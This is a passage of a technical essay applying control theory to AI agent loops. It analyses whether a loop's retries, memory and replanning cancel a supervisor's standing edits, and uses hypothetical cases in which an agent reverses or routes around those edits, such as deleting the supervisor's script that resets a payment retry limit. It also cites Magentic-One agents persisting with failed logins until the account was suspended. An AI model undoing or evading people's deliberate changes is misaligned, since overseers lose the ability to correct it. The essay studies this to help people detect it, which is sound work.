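To remove the gap at each count, the agent has to add 20 lines even on a day when it finds none missing. It needs an accumulator to do this, unless somebody tells it about the deletions or builds in a fixed extra amount. Suppose it increases a stored number by a tenth of the gap each day, then adds half the gap, as before, plus the stored number of lines. The gap peaks at about 29 lines on the third day and then shrinks toward zero, while the stored number settles at 20. The agent then fills the file to 120 lines each day, and the supervisor's deletion brings it back to 100 before the next count.

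A single deletion is a constant change to the plant's output, because the file would stay 20 lines shorter if nobody acted. According to Boyd's slides, an integrator in either the plant or the controller will remove such a change. A daily deletion acts at the plant's input, alongside the agent's own additions, and Boyd lists an integrator in the controller as the condition for rejecting it.

This table gives the number of lines missing at the count once each loop has settled:

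| Loop | After one deletion of 20 lines | With 20 lines deleted every cycle |
|---|---|---|
| New report each time, request always 100 | 0 | 20 |
| New report each time, request is 100 plus half the last error | 0 | 13.3 |
| New report each time, request builds on the last request | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting file, agent adds half the missing lines | 0 | 40 |
| Lasting file, agent also keeps a running total | 0 | 0 |

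All five loops completely erase a single deletion, including one that doesn't use the count, so an edit's disappearance is not evidence of integral action. A supervisor who deletes 20 lines once and finds them back a week later can't tell from this whether the loop would leave all, some or none of a standing rule in force.

### Kubernetes and Argo CD revert changes without a running total

Loops like the lasting file already run at large scale in ordinary software. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on a group of servers, or cluster. Its controllers are loops that compare the cluster's current state with the desired state that people record in a field called the spec. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* uses a thermostat as an example of such a loop.

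Suppose the spec asks for five copies of a web server and an engineer shuts down two. The controller finds three running and starts two more. Under the basic pattern, it responds to the tenth shutdown the same way as the first, because it works from the current difference between the number of copies in the spec and the number running. GoLinuxCloud's tutorial *Desired State vs Actual State in Kubernetes* calls this design "level-triggered", meaning that the controller acts on the current state and not on the events that led to it. If the engineer wants three copies, she has to change the number in the spec.

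People can also write their own Kubernetes controllers, often called operators, to manage a particular application. In *The feedback loops behind Kubernetes*, Arslan describes an operator as the same kind of feedback controller as a thermostat or a car's cruise control. A programmer can add a running total to an operator, so the basic pattern doesn't determine how a particular operator behaves.

Argo CD makes a Kubernetes cluster match a set of configuration files stored in Git, which records every version of them. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, the tool does not automatically correct manual changes to the running cluster by default. It normally applies each version of the files only once, so an engineer's emergency fix can last until somebody saves a new version in Git. Argo CD picks up the new version within about three minutes at its default settings.

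With an option called self-heal turned on, Argo CD instead reapplies the Git version whenever the cluster departs from it, after a timeout that is 5 seconds by default. Argo CD keeps track of which version it last applied and can limit its retries after a failure, so it isn't strictly memoryless. But the documentation describes no running total of past differences that would make the next correction larger.

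The self-heal option determines whether an engineer's fix lasts seconds or days, and a person can't tell which by looking at the fix. Turning it off doesn't fully protect the fix. According to Argo CD's documentation, if an application's configuration comes from several sources, a change in one can trigger an update that removes a manual change to a part that came from another. Argo CD also can't roll an application back to an earlier version while automatic updates are on, so an engineer who wants the old version has to put it in Git or switch the updates off first.

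When a loop undoes an edit all at once, the fraction of time a repeated edit is in force measures how much of it survives. If a script makes the engineer's change once a minute and self-heal undoes it about 5 seconds later, her change is in force roughly 8 percent of the time. The script that resets the retry limit before each test run may be no more effective. If the agent restores the limit to five just after each run, customers have a limit of five for most of the day.

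Kubernetes and Argo CD do all of this without a language model. They are evidence that a loop can persistently undo human changes without accumulating any error, but they don't establish whether a particular AI agent works the same way.

### What trained controllers leave behind

People wrote the rules that Kubernetes follows, but training shapes much of an AI system's response, so we can't tell from the code whether the system will cancel a persistent disturbance. The closest measurements come from experiments in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. These experiments involve motors, power grids and fusion machines, and none tested a human edit or a language-model agent.

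Controllers trained by reinforcement learning often settle near their target without reaching it. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, give two reasons: the neural network only approximates the best response, and training has to stop at some point. They add that most reinforcement-learning methods use networks that keep nothing from one step to the next. An accumulator therefore has to be added to such a network.

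Weber and colleagues added an integrator by giving the network an extra output for each action. The integrator summed this output over time, and the total became part of the action. They tested the design on two simulated tasks: holding the voltage of a small power grid steady while the load changed, and making the current in an electric motor follow a changing target. For each task they trained 550 controllers with the integrator and 550 without it, because results vary with the random starting point.

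They then took the best controller of each type and scored it on 20 steady cases, leaving out the period just after each change. The score is based on the square root of the error. In this table the minus signs are gone, so zero is perfect and lower is better:

| Task | Trained controller | Trained controller with integrator | Conventional proportional-integral controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid voltage | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
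| Motor current | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

The integrator helped on both tasks. Weber and colleagues report improvements of up to 52 percent, and of more than 38 percent for the motor, but those percentages match the share of the score that remained with the integrator. The scores fell by 48 percent for the grid and 62 percent for the motor. Because the scores average square roots, these reductions don't translate directly into percentages of the error.

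On the motor task, the trained controller with the integrator still did far worse than the conventional one. The zero-error proof suggests this is because the integrator added up an output of the network, not the error itself. When such a loop settles, that output must be zero, but a network can produce zero while some error remains. The settings may also have contributed, since Weber and colleagues had tuned them for the grid. The integrator also made training less reliable, and on the motor task the median controller did slightly worse with it than without it.

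Later work gave controllers the accumulated or averaged error more directly. Two of these studies concern tokamaks, machines that use magnetic fields to hold plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) gave the network the average past error in the plasma's electric current. In simulation, this considerably reduced the steady bias in the current. The comparison used three training runs with the extra signal and three without.

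*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison of controllers, which had to keep the plasma at the right height. The researchers designed or trained each controller on a simulation of one plasma discharge and tested it on a simulation of another, so differences between the two caused the lasting disturbance. They weighted error by elapsed time, so later errors counted more.

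Adding the accumulated error cut this measure from 14.14 to 3.06 for the reinforcement-learning controller, and from 96.07 to 9.20 for a conventional controller designed from a model of the plant. The conventional controller never stayed within 5 millimetres of its target for the required 20 milliseconds without the accumulated error, but did so after 79 milliseconds with it. The reinforcement-learning controller needed more voltage to achieve its improvement. Its average coil voltage rose from 24.4 to 30.3 volts, much as the agent in the report example has to request 120 lines to get 100. These figures come from a single simulated discharge, but the large change in the conventional controller is what the theory predicts for a loop that had lacked integral action.

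A trained controller can also reach its target without an accumulator in the finished loop. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, put the accumulated error into the reward. During training, a simulated car lost points for lasting errors in its distance from the car ahead. The steady error fell from 27 centimetres to less than 1. But the finished controller received only the current spacing error, the difference in speed and its own acceleration, so it could not store the correction needed to cancel a new disturbance.

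The car ahead also drove at a constant speed, so the experiment did not test whether the controller could cancel a lasting push. A small error under normal conditions is therefore weak evidence of how much of a standing rule would survive in a loop. An agent that reliably writes 100-line reports may have learned to do so without adding up its past errors, and in that case it might leave most of a 20-line cut in place.

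The closest match to the 120-line request is a robot control design from *Adviser-Actor-Critic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025). A conventional controller with integral action, called the adviser, sits between the real goal and a trained network. If the robot keeps stopping short, the adviser gives the network a "fake goal", chosen so that the robot's usual miss brings it to the real one. In their test, a small four-rotor aircraft that had to tilt by 5 degrees reached the angle precisely with the adviser and failed to reach it without, although the evidence is a single pair of plots.

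In this design the accumulator is outside the trained network, which only responds to the goal it receives. A language-model agent could be arranged the same way. If the harness raised its request after every short report, the loop would have integral action even though the model started each cycle with no record of the previous one. Examining only the model would not reveal the accumulation.

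## Find what accumulates in retries, progress checks and stored failures

How much of a standing rule survives depends largely on whether the loop carries something from one cycle to the next. In the report example, the agent either added to its previous request or started again from 100 lines. The documentation of a real agent describes retries, progress checks, memory and replanning, but only some of these accumulate anything. An accumulator stores something that grows while the check keeps failing, and the stored amount affects the next action. A log that grows with every failure is not an accumulator if it is never fed back into the loop.

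### What a progress check lets through

A progress check compares the result with the target and stores nothing, but its tolerance determines which edits the loop responds to. If any report within 5 lines of 100 passes, a supervisor's rule that removes 4 lines from each day's report never makes the check fail, so her whole edit remains. Small deletions from a lasting file add up, however. If she deletes 4 lines on Monday and 4 more on Tuesday, the file is 8 lines short and the agent starts to repair it.

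The old payment test fails the same way whether the retry limit is one or four, so the agent has to work out the size of its correction from something else, such as the error message.

Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes two kinds of checks in the Hermes agent. A *quality gate* is a command, such as a test run, that must succeed before the agent's goal can count as complete. If the gate fails, the last part of its output becomes the agent's next prompt. If every gate passes, a judge model reads the end of the agent's latest response and decides whether the work is finished. Hermes never reuses a failed gate's old result but runs the gate again, so its result depends only on the current state of the files. If the judge hits an error, such as a network fault, Hermes treats the verdict as "continue". The agent can therefore keep working when nothing is wrong with the result,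 and a supervisor might mistake this for a reaction to her edit.

### Retries that repeat and retries that escalate

An agent that requests 100 lines, finds 80 and requests 100 again has accumulated nothing. After three retries, all 20 lines are still missing. Because a language model's responses vary, a retry may succeed by luck, but the tenth attempt has the same chance as the first.

Repeated attempts can still have effects that accumulate in the plant. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of agents that could not log in to a test website because of a configuration mistake. The agents kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset the password. They might have seen the same failed login if a person had deliberately revoked their access.

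Now suppose each retry asks for 5 more lines than the last attempt, and the agent may retry three times. It requests 100, 105, 110 and 115 lines, and the supervisor's rule cuts 20 lines from each, leaving 80, 85, 90 and 95. By the last retry, the agent has recovered 15 of the 20 lines it lost at first. The growing request is an accumulator, and the retry limit restricts how large it can grow.

The next day's result depends on where the agent starts. If it goes back to 100 lines, the supervisor keeps 5 lines of her edit every day. If it starts from 115, its first retry brings the report to 100 lines and undoes her edit. A coding agent often starts from the higher point because its partial repairs stay in the files.

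In Hermes, each gate allows three retries by default, after which the goal pauses until a person steps in. The goal also has a default budget of 20 turns, and resuming it resets the turn count to zero. A supervisor who relies on such a limit to protect her edit therefore needs to know who is likely to resume the goal and whether that person knows about the edit.

Some limits depend on progress instead of a fixed number of attempts. *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) gives an example of a goal that stops after two consecutive turns without improvement, and after 10 turns in any case. If the supervisor's rule kept only the first 80 lines, the two-turn condition would stop the agent quickly, because no request could change the count. But the two-turn condition would never stop an agent that halves its error every day, since each report is better than the last. It therefore protects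 an edit that blocks the agent completely, but not one that the agent can gradually cancel. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* has a similar gap. By default, it gives up on a stuck turn after five minutes without progress, but any progress restarts the clock, and total work has no limit unless a developer sets one.

### How Reflexion carries failures forward

A retry can also carry a written record of what went wrong before, a design that *Reflexion* (2023) made well known. One model attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model turns the attempt and its score into a short written lesson. The first model reads the lesson before its next attempt, so stored failures can change what the loop does next even though the model's weights stay the same. *Honest Lying* (2026) reports that Reflexion solved 91 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval, against 80 percent for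 GPT-4 without reflection.

How long a lesson lasts depends on how many lessons the memory can hold. *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (2023) notes that Reflexion kept between one and three, because each lesson makes the model's input longer. A version in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps at most three, and once it is full, each new lesson replaces the oldest.

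Suppose such a memory controlled the status report, and each entry added half of one past error to the basic request of 100 lines:

| Day | Error with unlimited memory | Error with three entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| Settled | 0 | 8 |

On the fifth day, the record of the first 20-line shortfall drops out of the memory, so the request falls and the supervisor's edit regains much of its effect. If she had checked only on the first four days, she would have concluded that the loop was about to cancel her rule completely. The calculation assumes that entries in the memory add up like numbers, which written lessons may not do.

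Other agents keep their lessons for longer. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent fails a coding problem three times, concludes that it keeps forgetting to handle empty lists, and stores that in a lasting memory outside the conversation. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes ExpeL, a system that extracts rules from past mistakes and applies them to new tasks. With that kind of memory, a human edit could affect jobs the human never touched. After a few failures in the payment program, the agent might store the rule that payment functions need five retries, then write five into a different program before any test has run.

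Training can also improve an agent's response to failure. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) disturbs the tool results in 557 practice environments, collects examples of successful recovery, and trains a model on them. The model may then be better at getting around obstacles, including those a person put there. But the training ends before the job starts, so it doesn't give the loop a total that grows while an edit remains in place.

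### How Magentic-One counts stalls and changes its plan

Magentic-One shows several of these features in one system. An agent called the Orchestrator makes a plan and assigns the work to four others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator keeps two written records, which Fourney and colleagues call ledgers, and a counter:

| Part | What it holds | When it changes | Role in the loop |
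|---|---|---|---|
| Progress ledger | Answers to five questions, including whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress | Every round | Measurement and comparison |
| Stall counter | How long the team has been stuck | Rises when the Orchestrator detects repetition or a lack of progress | Accumulator of time without progress |
| Task ledger | Facts, guesses and the plan | When the Orchestrator replans | Memory that carries lessons from one plan to the next |
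| Agents' contexts | The conversation so far | Cleared after each new plan | Memory that lasts for one plan |

The team continues with its plan until the counter goes above 2. The Orchestrator then considers what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently. After that, it updates the task ledger and writes a new plan.

Suppose a team with this design worked on the payment program, where the supervisor's script resets the limit to one before every test run. For three rounds, the coding agent sets the limit to five and the test fails. The counter reaches 3, so the Orchestrator replans. The new plan might be to find out what keeps changing the limit, and the plan after that might be to delete the script.

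The stall counter adds up time rather than error, so a round that ends one line short raises it as much as one that ends fifty lines short. When the count passes the threshold, the team changes its route, whereas integral action would push harder in the same direction, as when the report agent keeps raising its request. A report agent with a stall counter might request 100 lines three times and then publish the report from a folder that the supervisor's rule doesn't cover.

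Such a switch can defeat edits that integral action cannot. For example, the rule that keeps only the first 80 lines has no effect on a report sent by another route. A switch can also help the supervisor, because the new plan may be to ask her what she wants.

Eslami and Yu also separate gradual adaptation from switching between strategies. They prove that their stability guarantee requires a system that adapts faster to switch less often, and they warn that always choosing the strategy that currently looks best can destabilise a loop. Magentic-One's stall threshold gives each plan a few rounds to work, which has a similar effect to the minimum time between switches in their theorem. The theorem depends on bounds that would be hard to establish for a language model, so it doesn't provide a value for the threshold.

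The design is now part of a commercial product. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that a version of it was stable in both of the framework's programming languages. The developer sets limits on rounds, stalls and resets, which are 10, 3 and 2 in Microsoft's sample code. A reset happens when the number of consecutive rounds without progress exceeds the stall limit, which in this case takes four rounds. If the 10 rounds cover the whole job, a team that makes no progress gets four rounds on its first plan, four on its second and two on its third. An edit that holds through all 10 rounds survives that run. A deployed system may use different limits.

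Only consecutive stalls count. If the payment team gets the test to pass in one round and the script undoes the repair in the next, the Orchestrator may record progress often enough to keep the counter low. The team could then spend all its rounds on the same repair. Microsoft also offers a review step where a person approves or revises each plan, and a flag there shows whether a stall caused the replanning. The flag may be an early sign that the agents have run into somebody's standing rule.

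Fourney and colleagues tested how well Magentic-One solves tasks, but did not test human edits. When they replaced the Orchestrator with a simple one that only chose the next agent, performance on a set of general assistant tasks fell by 31 percent. The change removed the ledgers, planning and stall detection together, so the figure does not show how much the stall counter contributes.

They also used GPT-4o to label the errors in the team's logs. The most common error was repeating actions that had already failed, such as rerunning an unsuccessful web search, and the second most common was marking a task complete without enough verification. Both errors would tend to protect a human edit, because an agent that repeats itself doesn't find a way around the edit, and one that skips the check may never notice it. The tests date from 2024, and a more capable model would probably make both errors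 less often. A model upgrade might therefore undo an edit that has held for months, even if nobody changes the rest of the loop.

### Why a loop that changes after every failure cannot settle

Suppose a loop must change its action every time its check fails, and a supervisor's edit is keeping the check from passing. The loop can't settle, because settling would mean repeating the same action, and each failed check requires a different one. The proof that integral action leaves no steady error has the same form, except that a growing total of past error, rather than a rule, forces the action to change.

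A loop that follows the rule can therefore end up in only these ways:

- It finds an action that makes the check pass. This may mean reversing the edit, working around it or changing the check.
- It reaches a limit on attempts, time or money, or it concludes that the goal is impossible. The edit then stays in place, at least until somebody restarts the loop.
- It keeps changing its action. For example, it might alternate between two repairs that each break a different test.

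If the rule requires a change only after three failures in a row, as in the payment team's case, the loop can go three cycles without making a change, but not forever.

This property is an inference from control theory that holds for any loop that obeys the rule. A particular AI agent may not obey it, and the repeated actions in Magentic-One's logs show that agents sometimes do not.

The property is also weaker than integral action. An integral controller with suitable settings moves toward zero error. The rule only requires the action to change, and the change may be in the wrong direction. Such a loop removes an edit sooner if it searches well.

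A record of failures improves the search even if it keeps no running total. Suppose an agent has ten ways to try to make the payment test pass, and only one works. An agent that picks at random each time has a 34 percent chance of finding it in four attempts and a 65 percent chance in ten. An agent that records its failures and never repeats one has a 40 percent chance in four attempts and is certain to find it by the tenth. The record therefore makes little difference to whether the edit survives when the retry limit is low, but it can decide the outcome when the limit is high.

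### Leaks, summaries and notes on disk

In most accumulators, the stored total gradually fades, which control engineers call a *leak*. Suppose the report agent keeps 90 percent of its stored extra lines each day and adds half the new error. Once the loop settles, the daily loss equals the daily addition, so a tenth of the stored amount equals half the error, and the stored amount is five times the error. The two add up to the supervisor's 20 lines, so the error is 20/6, or about 3.3 lines.

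For an edit of size *d*, a loop that keeps a share *r* of its total each cycle and adds a share *g* of the error settles at:

*residual = d / (1 + g / (1 − r))*

With *g* at one half, the 20-line edit gives these results:

| Share of the total kept each day | Lines of the edit that survive |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 |
| 99 percent | 0.4 |
| 90 percent | 3.3 |
| 50 percent | 10 |
| None | 13.3 |

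The last row describes the agent that responds only to the latest error. The loop therefore stays close to integral action when the leak is slow and comes close to proportional action when it is fast.

In the linear version of their model, Eslami and Yu include a leak, so an agent's memory fades to nothing unless new information arrives. They do this for stability, but with the leak, memory alone cannot hold a constant correction when the error is zero. They don't assume a leak in their nonlinear model, and they note that an unbounded memory may cause drift.

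In a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent of a leak is *context compaction*, the summarising of a long conversation. Compaction removes a lot at once, unlike the steady 10 percent in the calculation. Suppose the agent adds half of each day's error to a running total and loses the whole total after every fifth report. The errors run 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, then return to 20. On average 7.75 lines of the edit survive, but the supervisor sees her rule work fully on only one day in five and fade over the next four.

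The accumulator survives if the summary records that the last request was for 118 lines, even if every other detail is lost. If the summary records only that the reports have been short, the agent may have to start again from 100.

Hermes stores its quality gates outside the conversation, and they survive compaction. The prompts that report each failure are ordinary messages in the conversation, so compaction can shorten or drop them. The agent may then face the same failed test without a record of what it tried. The loop would keep pursuing the target but have to work out again how to reach it. Magentic-One similarly discards what it has learned at the end of each task, and Fourney and colleagues describe its agents repeatedly rediscovering the same solutions.

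Notes on disk give the model a record of the previous day that it would otherwise lack. Suppose the harness saves the line "last request: 110" to a file and includes it in the next morning's prompt. If the model adds half the new error to that number, the loop has full integral action. The file is the accumulator, so deleting it would erase what the loop has accumulated.

An agent that can write files may create an accumulator without anyone designing one, by leaving itself a progress note and reading it in the next session. The place to look for it is whatever the agent writes and later rereads, including to-do lists, saved plans and code comments.

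### When a written log behaves like a sum

One objection to this analogy is that integral action adds up numbers, but a language model's failure log is text. Ten notes that say "the report was too short" do not necessarily have ten times the effect of one.

The objection is correct for many logs. *Self-evolving Agents with reflective and memory-augmented abilities* (2024) writes its memory update as a union of sets, *M ← M ∪ {r}*, where *M* is the memory and *r* is the new lesson. Taken literally, adding the same lesson twice has no further effect, whereas adding 10 to a sum twice raises it by 20. A list of failed attempts helps an agent avoid repeating them, as in the search for a working repair, but it doesn't measure how strongly the agent should act.

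But even a very short log can behave like a sum. Suppose each morning's note records how many lines the agent requested, how many were missing, and how many to request next. Each request builds on the one before, so the latest note already contains the effect of all the earlier ones. The agent could keep only that note and still remove the whole 20-line edit. The three-entry memory let 8 lines survive because its entries recorded separate errors and didn't carry the latest request forward.

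The loop's behavior after the check passes is therefore a much better guide than the length of its log. An integral controller keeps applying its correction even when the error is zero. A log has the same effect if it leads the agent to request 120 lines on a morning when yesterday's report was exactly right. In the payment example, a note to set the limit back to five before each test run would have this effect, because the agent would undo the supervisor's change before any test had failed.

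A true sum also shrinks when the error reverses, as the heater's total did after someone shut the window. Written lessons may not. *Honest Lying* studies reflective agents that store a false account of why they failed and keep acting on it in later attempts. It also cites the risk that an agent will wrongly decide an approach always fails and never try it again. If such lessons stay in the log, they can keep counteracting an edit after the edit is gone.

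The supervisor's edit and a faulty library update would add the same amount to an error total, but a text log can also record the cause. If the agent writes that the supervisor lowered the limit on purpose because customers were paying twice, it may leave the limit alone when it later reads the log. But the agent could also misdiagnose the change and write that a library keeps corrupting the setting, which would give it a reason to restore five retries each time.

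### Accumulators in training

Some accumulators exist only while developers train a model. Developers often want a model to earn a high reward while it stays within a limit, for example on how often it does something unsafe. One standard method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model breaks the limit. The weight of the penalty is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the training software adjusts it:

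*λ ← max(0, λ + η × violation)*

Here *λ* is the multiplier, *η* sets how fast it changes, and the violation is the amount by which the model exceeds the limit. The multiplier grows while the model exceeds the limit and shrinks while the model is within it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this is integral control. They found that it causes the usual overshoot and oscillation, and reduced both by adding proportional and derivative terms.

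*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) later applied the same method to language-model training. It trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then used a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the balance between the two scores as the language model trained.

In the report example, suppose developers train the model itself to deliver reports of at least 100 lines, while the supervisor's rule removes 20 lines from every draft. The rest of the reward favours short drafts, so with no penalty the model writes 100 lines. Suppose it writes 50 more lines for each unit of the multiplier, which rises by 0.01 for each missing line. The shortfall then runs 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 over successive rounds of training, exactly as in the loop with the growing request. The multiplier settles at 0.4, and the model writes 120 lines. If the developers had fixed the multiplier at 0.2, the reports would have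 stayed 10 lines short.

When training ends, the multiplier stops changing, but the model still tends to write 120 lines. If the supervisor then removes her rule, the reports will have 120 lines, and no accumulator will bring them back down. If she instead changes the rule to remove 40 lines, the reports will have 80, and 20 lines of her new edit will remain in effect.

Accumulation in training can also support a human correction. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes training from human feedback as a control loop in which the model is the system under control and people's judgments are the feedback signal. The people who give those judgments help to set the target. If the supervisor's wish for 80-line reports were the limit in training, the multiplier would grow until the model wrote 80 lines, cancelling other influences that made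 the reports longer.

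## Check what complete cancellation requires under the internal model principle

The status-report agent can cancel a whole 20-line edit because it carries one number, its last request, from day to day. One number is enough because the supervisor's rule removes the same number of lines every time. If she removed more lines each day than the day before, or shortened only Monday's report, the same agent would leave some of her edit in place. The *internal model principle* is a result in control theory about what a loop must contain to cancel a given pattern of disturbance completely and keep cancelling it when conditions change.

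### What Francis and Wonham proved

The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known version in papers of 1975 and 1976. It covers loops that meet these conditions:

- The plant and the controller are linear, and the laws they follow don't change over time.
- A fixed set of linear equations, called the *exosystem*, generates the disturbances and targets, and these don't die away by themselves.
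- The loop is stable, and the error goes to zero wherever the exosystem starts.
- The error still goes to zero if the plant differs somewhat from the one the designer expected. The exosystem's equations and the controller stay as designed.

Francis and Wonham showed that such a controller must receive feedback of the quantity it regulates and contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure" of the outside signals (quoted in Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*). "Reduplicated" means that a loop regulating several quantities needs a copy of the model for each. Edward Davison showed in the same period that, for linear systems, a copy of the exosystem driven by the error is also sufficient if the designer adds a part that keeps the loop stable.

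The last condition in the list restricts the theorem to cancellation that survives changes in how the system behaves. Suppose a programmer knows about the supervisor's rule and makes the agent request 120 lines every day. The report has exactly 100 lines, although the agent measures nothing. But if the language model starts to write only 90 lines for every 100 requested, the report drops to 88 lines and stays there, whereas the agent that builds on its last request gets back to 100.

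In this example the exosystem is the supervisor's rule, not the supervisor. The rule's only dynamics are that the cut stays the same each day, and the agent's stored request reproduces them because it also stays the same once the error is zero.

### Why the pattern of an edit determines the memory

Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, gives a short argument for linear loops. Write the error that a disturbance produces as

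*error = (p/q) × disturbance*

where *p* and *q* are polynomials in *s*. Multiplying a signal by *s* means taking its rate of change, and dividing by *s* means adding it up over time. Dividing *q* by *p* gives *q = ap + b*, so we can rewrite the same equation as

*error = (1/a) × (disturbance − (b/p) × error)*

In this feedback loop, *b/p* acts on the error, so any factor of *p* appears in the denominator of the feedback path.

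A constant disturbance leaves no lasting error only if the loop responds to the disturbance's rate of change, which is zero. That requires *p* to have a factor *s*, so the feedback path contains 1/*s*, an integrator. A *ramp* grows at a steady rate, so the loop has to take the rate of change twice to get zero. *p* then needs a factor *s²*, and the feedback path contains two integrators. A sine wave of frequency *ω* leaves no lasting error only if *p* has a factor *s² + ω²*, which puts an oscillator of the same frequency in the feedback path.

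The status report shows how much difference this makes. The middle column of the table gives the result for the agent that adds half of each error to its last request:

| Supervisor's rule | What survives with one stored number | What a linear loop must store to cancel it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 20 lines every day | Nothing | The extra lines to request |
| Remove 20 lines, then 2 more each day | 4 lines every day | The extra lines and their daily growth |
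| Remove 20 lines on average, swinging 10 either way over 30 days | A swing of about 4 lines either way | The average, and two numbers that track the swing |
| Remove 20 lines on Mondays only | 19.8 lines on Mondays | Seven numbers, one for each day of the week |

With the growing rule, the supervisor's cut grows by 2 lines each day while the agent makes up half the error, so the error settles at 4 lines. To remove this remaining error, the agent needs a second running total. Suppose it adds a tenth of each error to this total, and adds the total to each new request. After a small overshoot, the total settles at 2. The request then rises by 2 lines a day even when the error is zero, and the supervisor's growing cut has no effect.

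The Monday rule stays almost fully in effect, but it also disturbs the reports that follow. Monday's short report raises the next request, so Tuesday's report is 10 lines too long, and the excess takes the rest of the week to fade. An agent could avoid this by basing each Monday's request on the previous Monday's, and likewise for the other days. Its Monday errors would then be 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 lines over successive weeks. Control engineers call this method *repetitive control*. In a loop that runs every hour, an agent would need to store 24 numbers to cancel an edit made at the same time each day.

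### A version for systems with finitely many states

Software moves from one state to the next in steps, so equations about rates of change describe it poorly. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that uses only sets and functions. It assumes a finite number of states and builds up as follows:

1. A state of the whole system consists of a state of the exosystem, a state of the controller and a state of the plant. A fixed rule determines each state from the one before. The exosystem changes by its own rule, which nothing in the loop can affect.
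2. Some states of the whole system count as good. In the standard case these are the states with zero error, such as those in which every test passes.
3. From any starting point, the system reaches a certain set of good states in a finite number of steps and never leaves it. The set contains exactly one state for each state of the exosystem.
4. While the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. Wonham calls this *error feedback*, because outside influences reach the controller only when there is an error.
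5. Different exosystem states lead, sooner or later, to different controller states. If two of them never do, they count as one.

Therefore, while the check keeps passing, the controller's states follow a rule of their own, which copies the exosystem's. No two exosystem states can share a controller state. If two did, there would be no error to distinguish them, so the controller would go through the same states in both cases forever, which step 5 rules out.

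Step 4 is an assumption here, but Wonham also derives it for loops that reach their target under a sufficiently wide range of changes to the exosystem and the plant. While the check passes, the controller's next state is the same under all those changes, so it can't depend on the parts those changes alter.

### Three standing edits and a one-bit memory

Suppose the old payment test expects exactly five retries, and its output shows whether the limit is too low, correct or too high. On every cycle, the agent writes the limit from scratch, without looking at the old value. The supervisor's script then adjusts it before the test runs, always by the same amount, which is −1, 0 or +1.

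| Standing edit | Limit the agent must write | Limit the test finds | Correction the agent must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| +1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Suppose the agent's memory has three states, one for each correction. The memory moves up one state when the limit is too low, moves down one when the limit is too high, and stays put when the test passes. The test then passes after at most two adjustments and keeps passing, whatever the edit and wherever the memory starts.

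While the check passes, the agent receives the same test result under all three edits. Only its memory can make it write 6 in one case and 4 in another, so it needs three distinct memory states that persist while the check passes.

A one-bit memory has only two states, so two of the edits would have to share one. The agent would then write the same limit for both edits, and it would be wrong for at least one of them. Suppose the two states stand for corrections of 0 and +1, and the script adds 1. The agent writes 5, the script changes it to 6, and the test fails. The agent responds by writing 4, and the test passes. On the next cycle there is no failure to respond to and no memory state for a correction of −1, so the agent writes 5 again, and the supervisor's edit takes effect on every other cycle.

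By the same reasoning, if the script could change the limit by any whole number from −10 to +10, the agent would need 21 states, which fit in five bits. If the script could apply a change of −1, 0 or +1 separately on each day of a repeating week, there would be 2,187 possible schedules and the agent would need 12 bits.

If the agent reads its own last setting from the file and adjusts that, the file supplies the memory. The theorem allows this because, as Wonham remarks, it does not require a sharp line between controller and plant.

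### A constant edit needs no model of the person

For a constant edit, the "internal model" is only a stored correction, which in the status report is the number 20. An agent can therefore cancel a constant edit completely without any record that a supervisor exists, so her absence from its plans and messages is not evidence that her edit will last.

The size of the memory probably won't protect her either. Twelve bits is less than two characters of ordinary text, and an agent's notes can hold thousands. As with the accumulators in the previous section, the outcome depends on whether the agent keeps the relevant note and acts on it while its check is passing.

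An edit that changes over time is harder to cancel exactly, but an AI agent has resources that a heater lacks. If it can read the date, it needs only two stored requests, one for Mondays and one for the other days. It might also notice in a dated log that the short reports all fall on Mondays, and write a note to request 20 more lines on that day. The agent would then have added a model of the weekly edit to the loop without a designer putting one there. This is an inference from what such agents can read and write, not a reported result.

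The principle can also help a person look for the cause of a cancellation. Suppose reports are still exactly 100 lines long every day, including Mondays, even after a model upgrade changes how many lines the agent gets for each line it requests. Something in the loop must be tracking the week, such as a dated log, a scheduled job or a rule about Mondays in the agent's notes.

Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, explain why integral action has succeeded widely while exact cancellation of other patterns has not. An integrator can match any constant disturbance and "requires no calibration at all". To cancel other patterns exactly, the controller's internal model needs exactly the right settings, such as the frequency of an oscillation.

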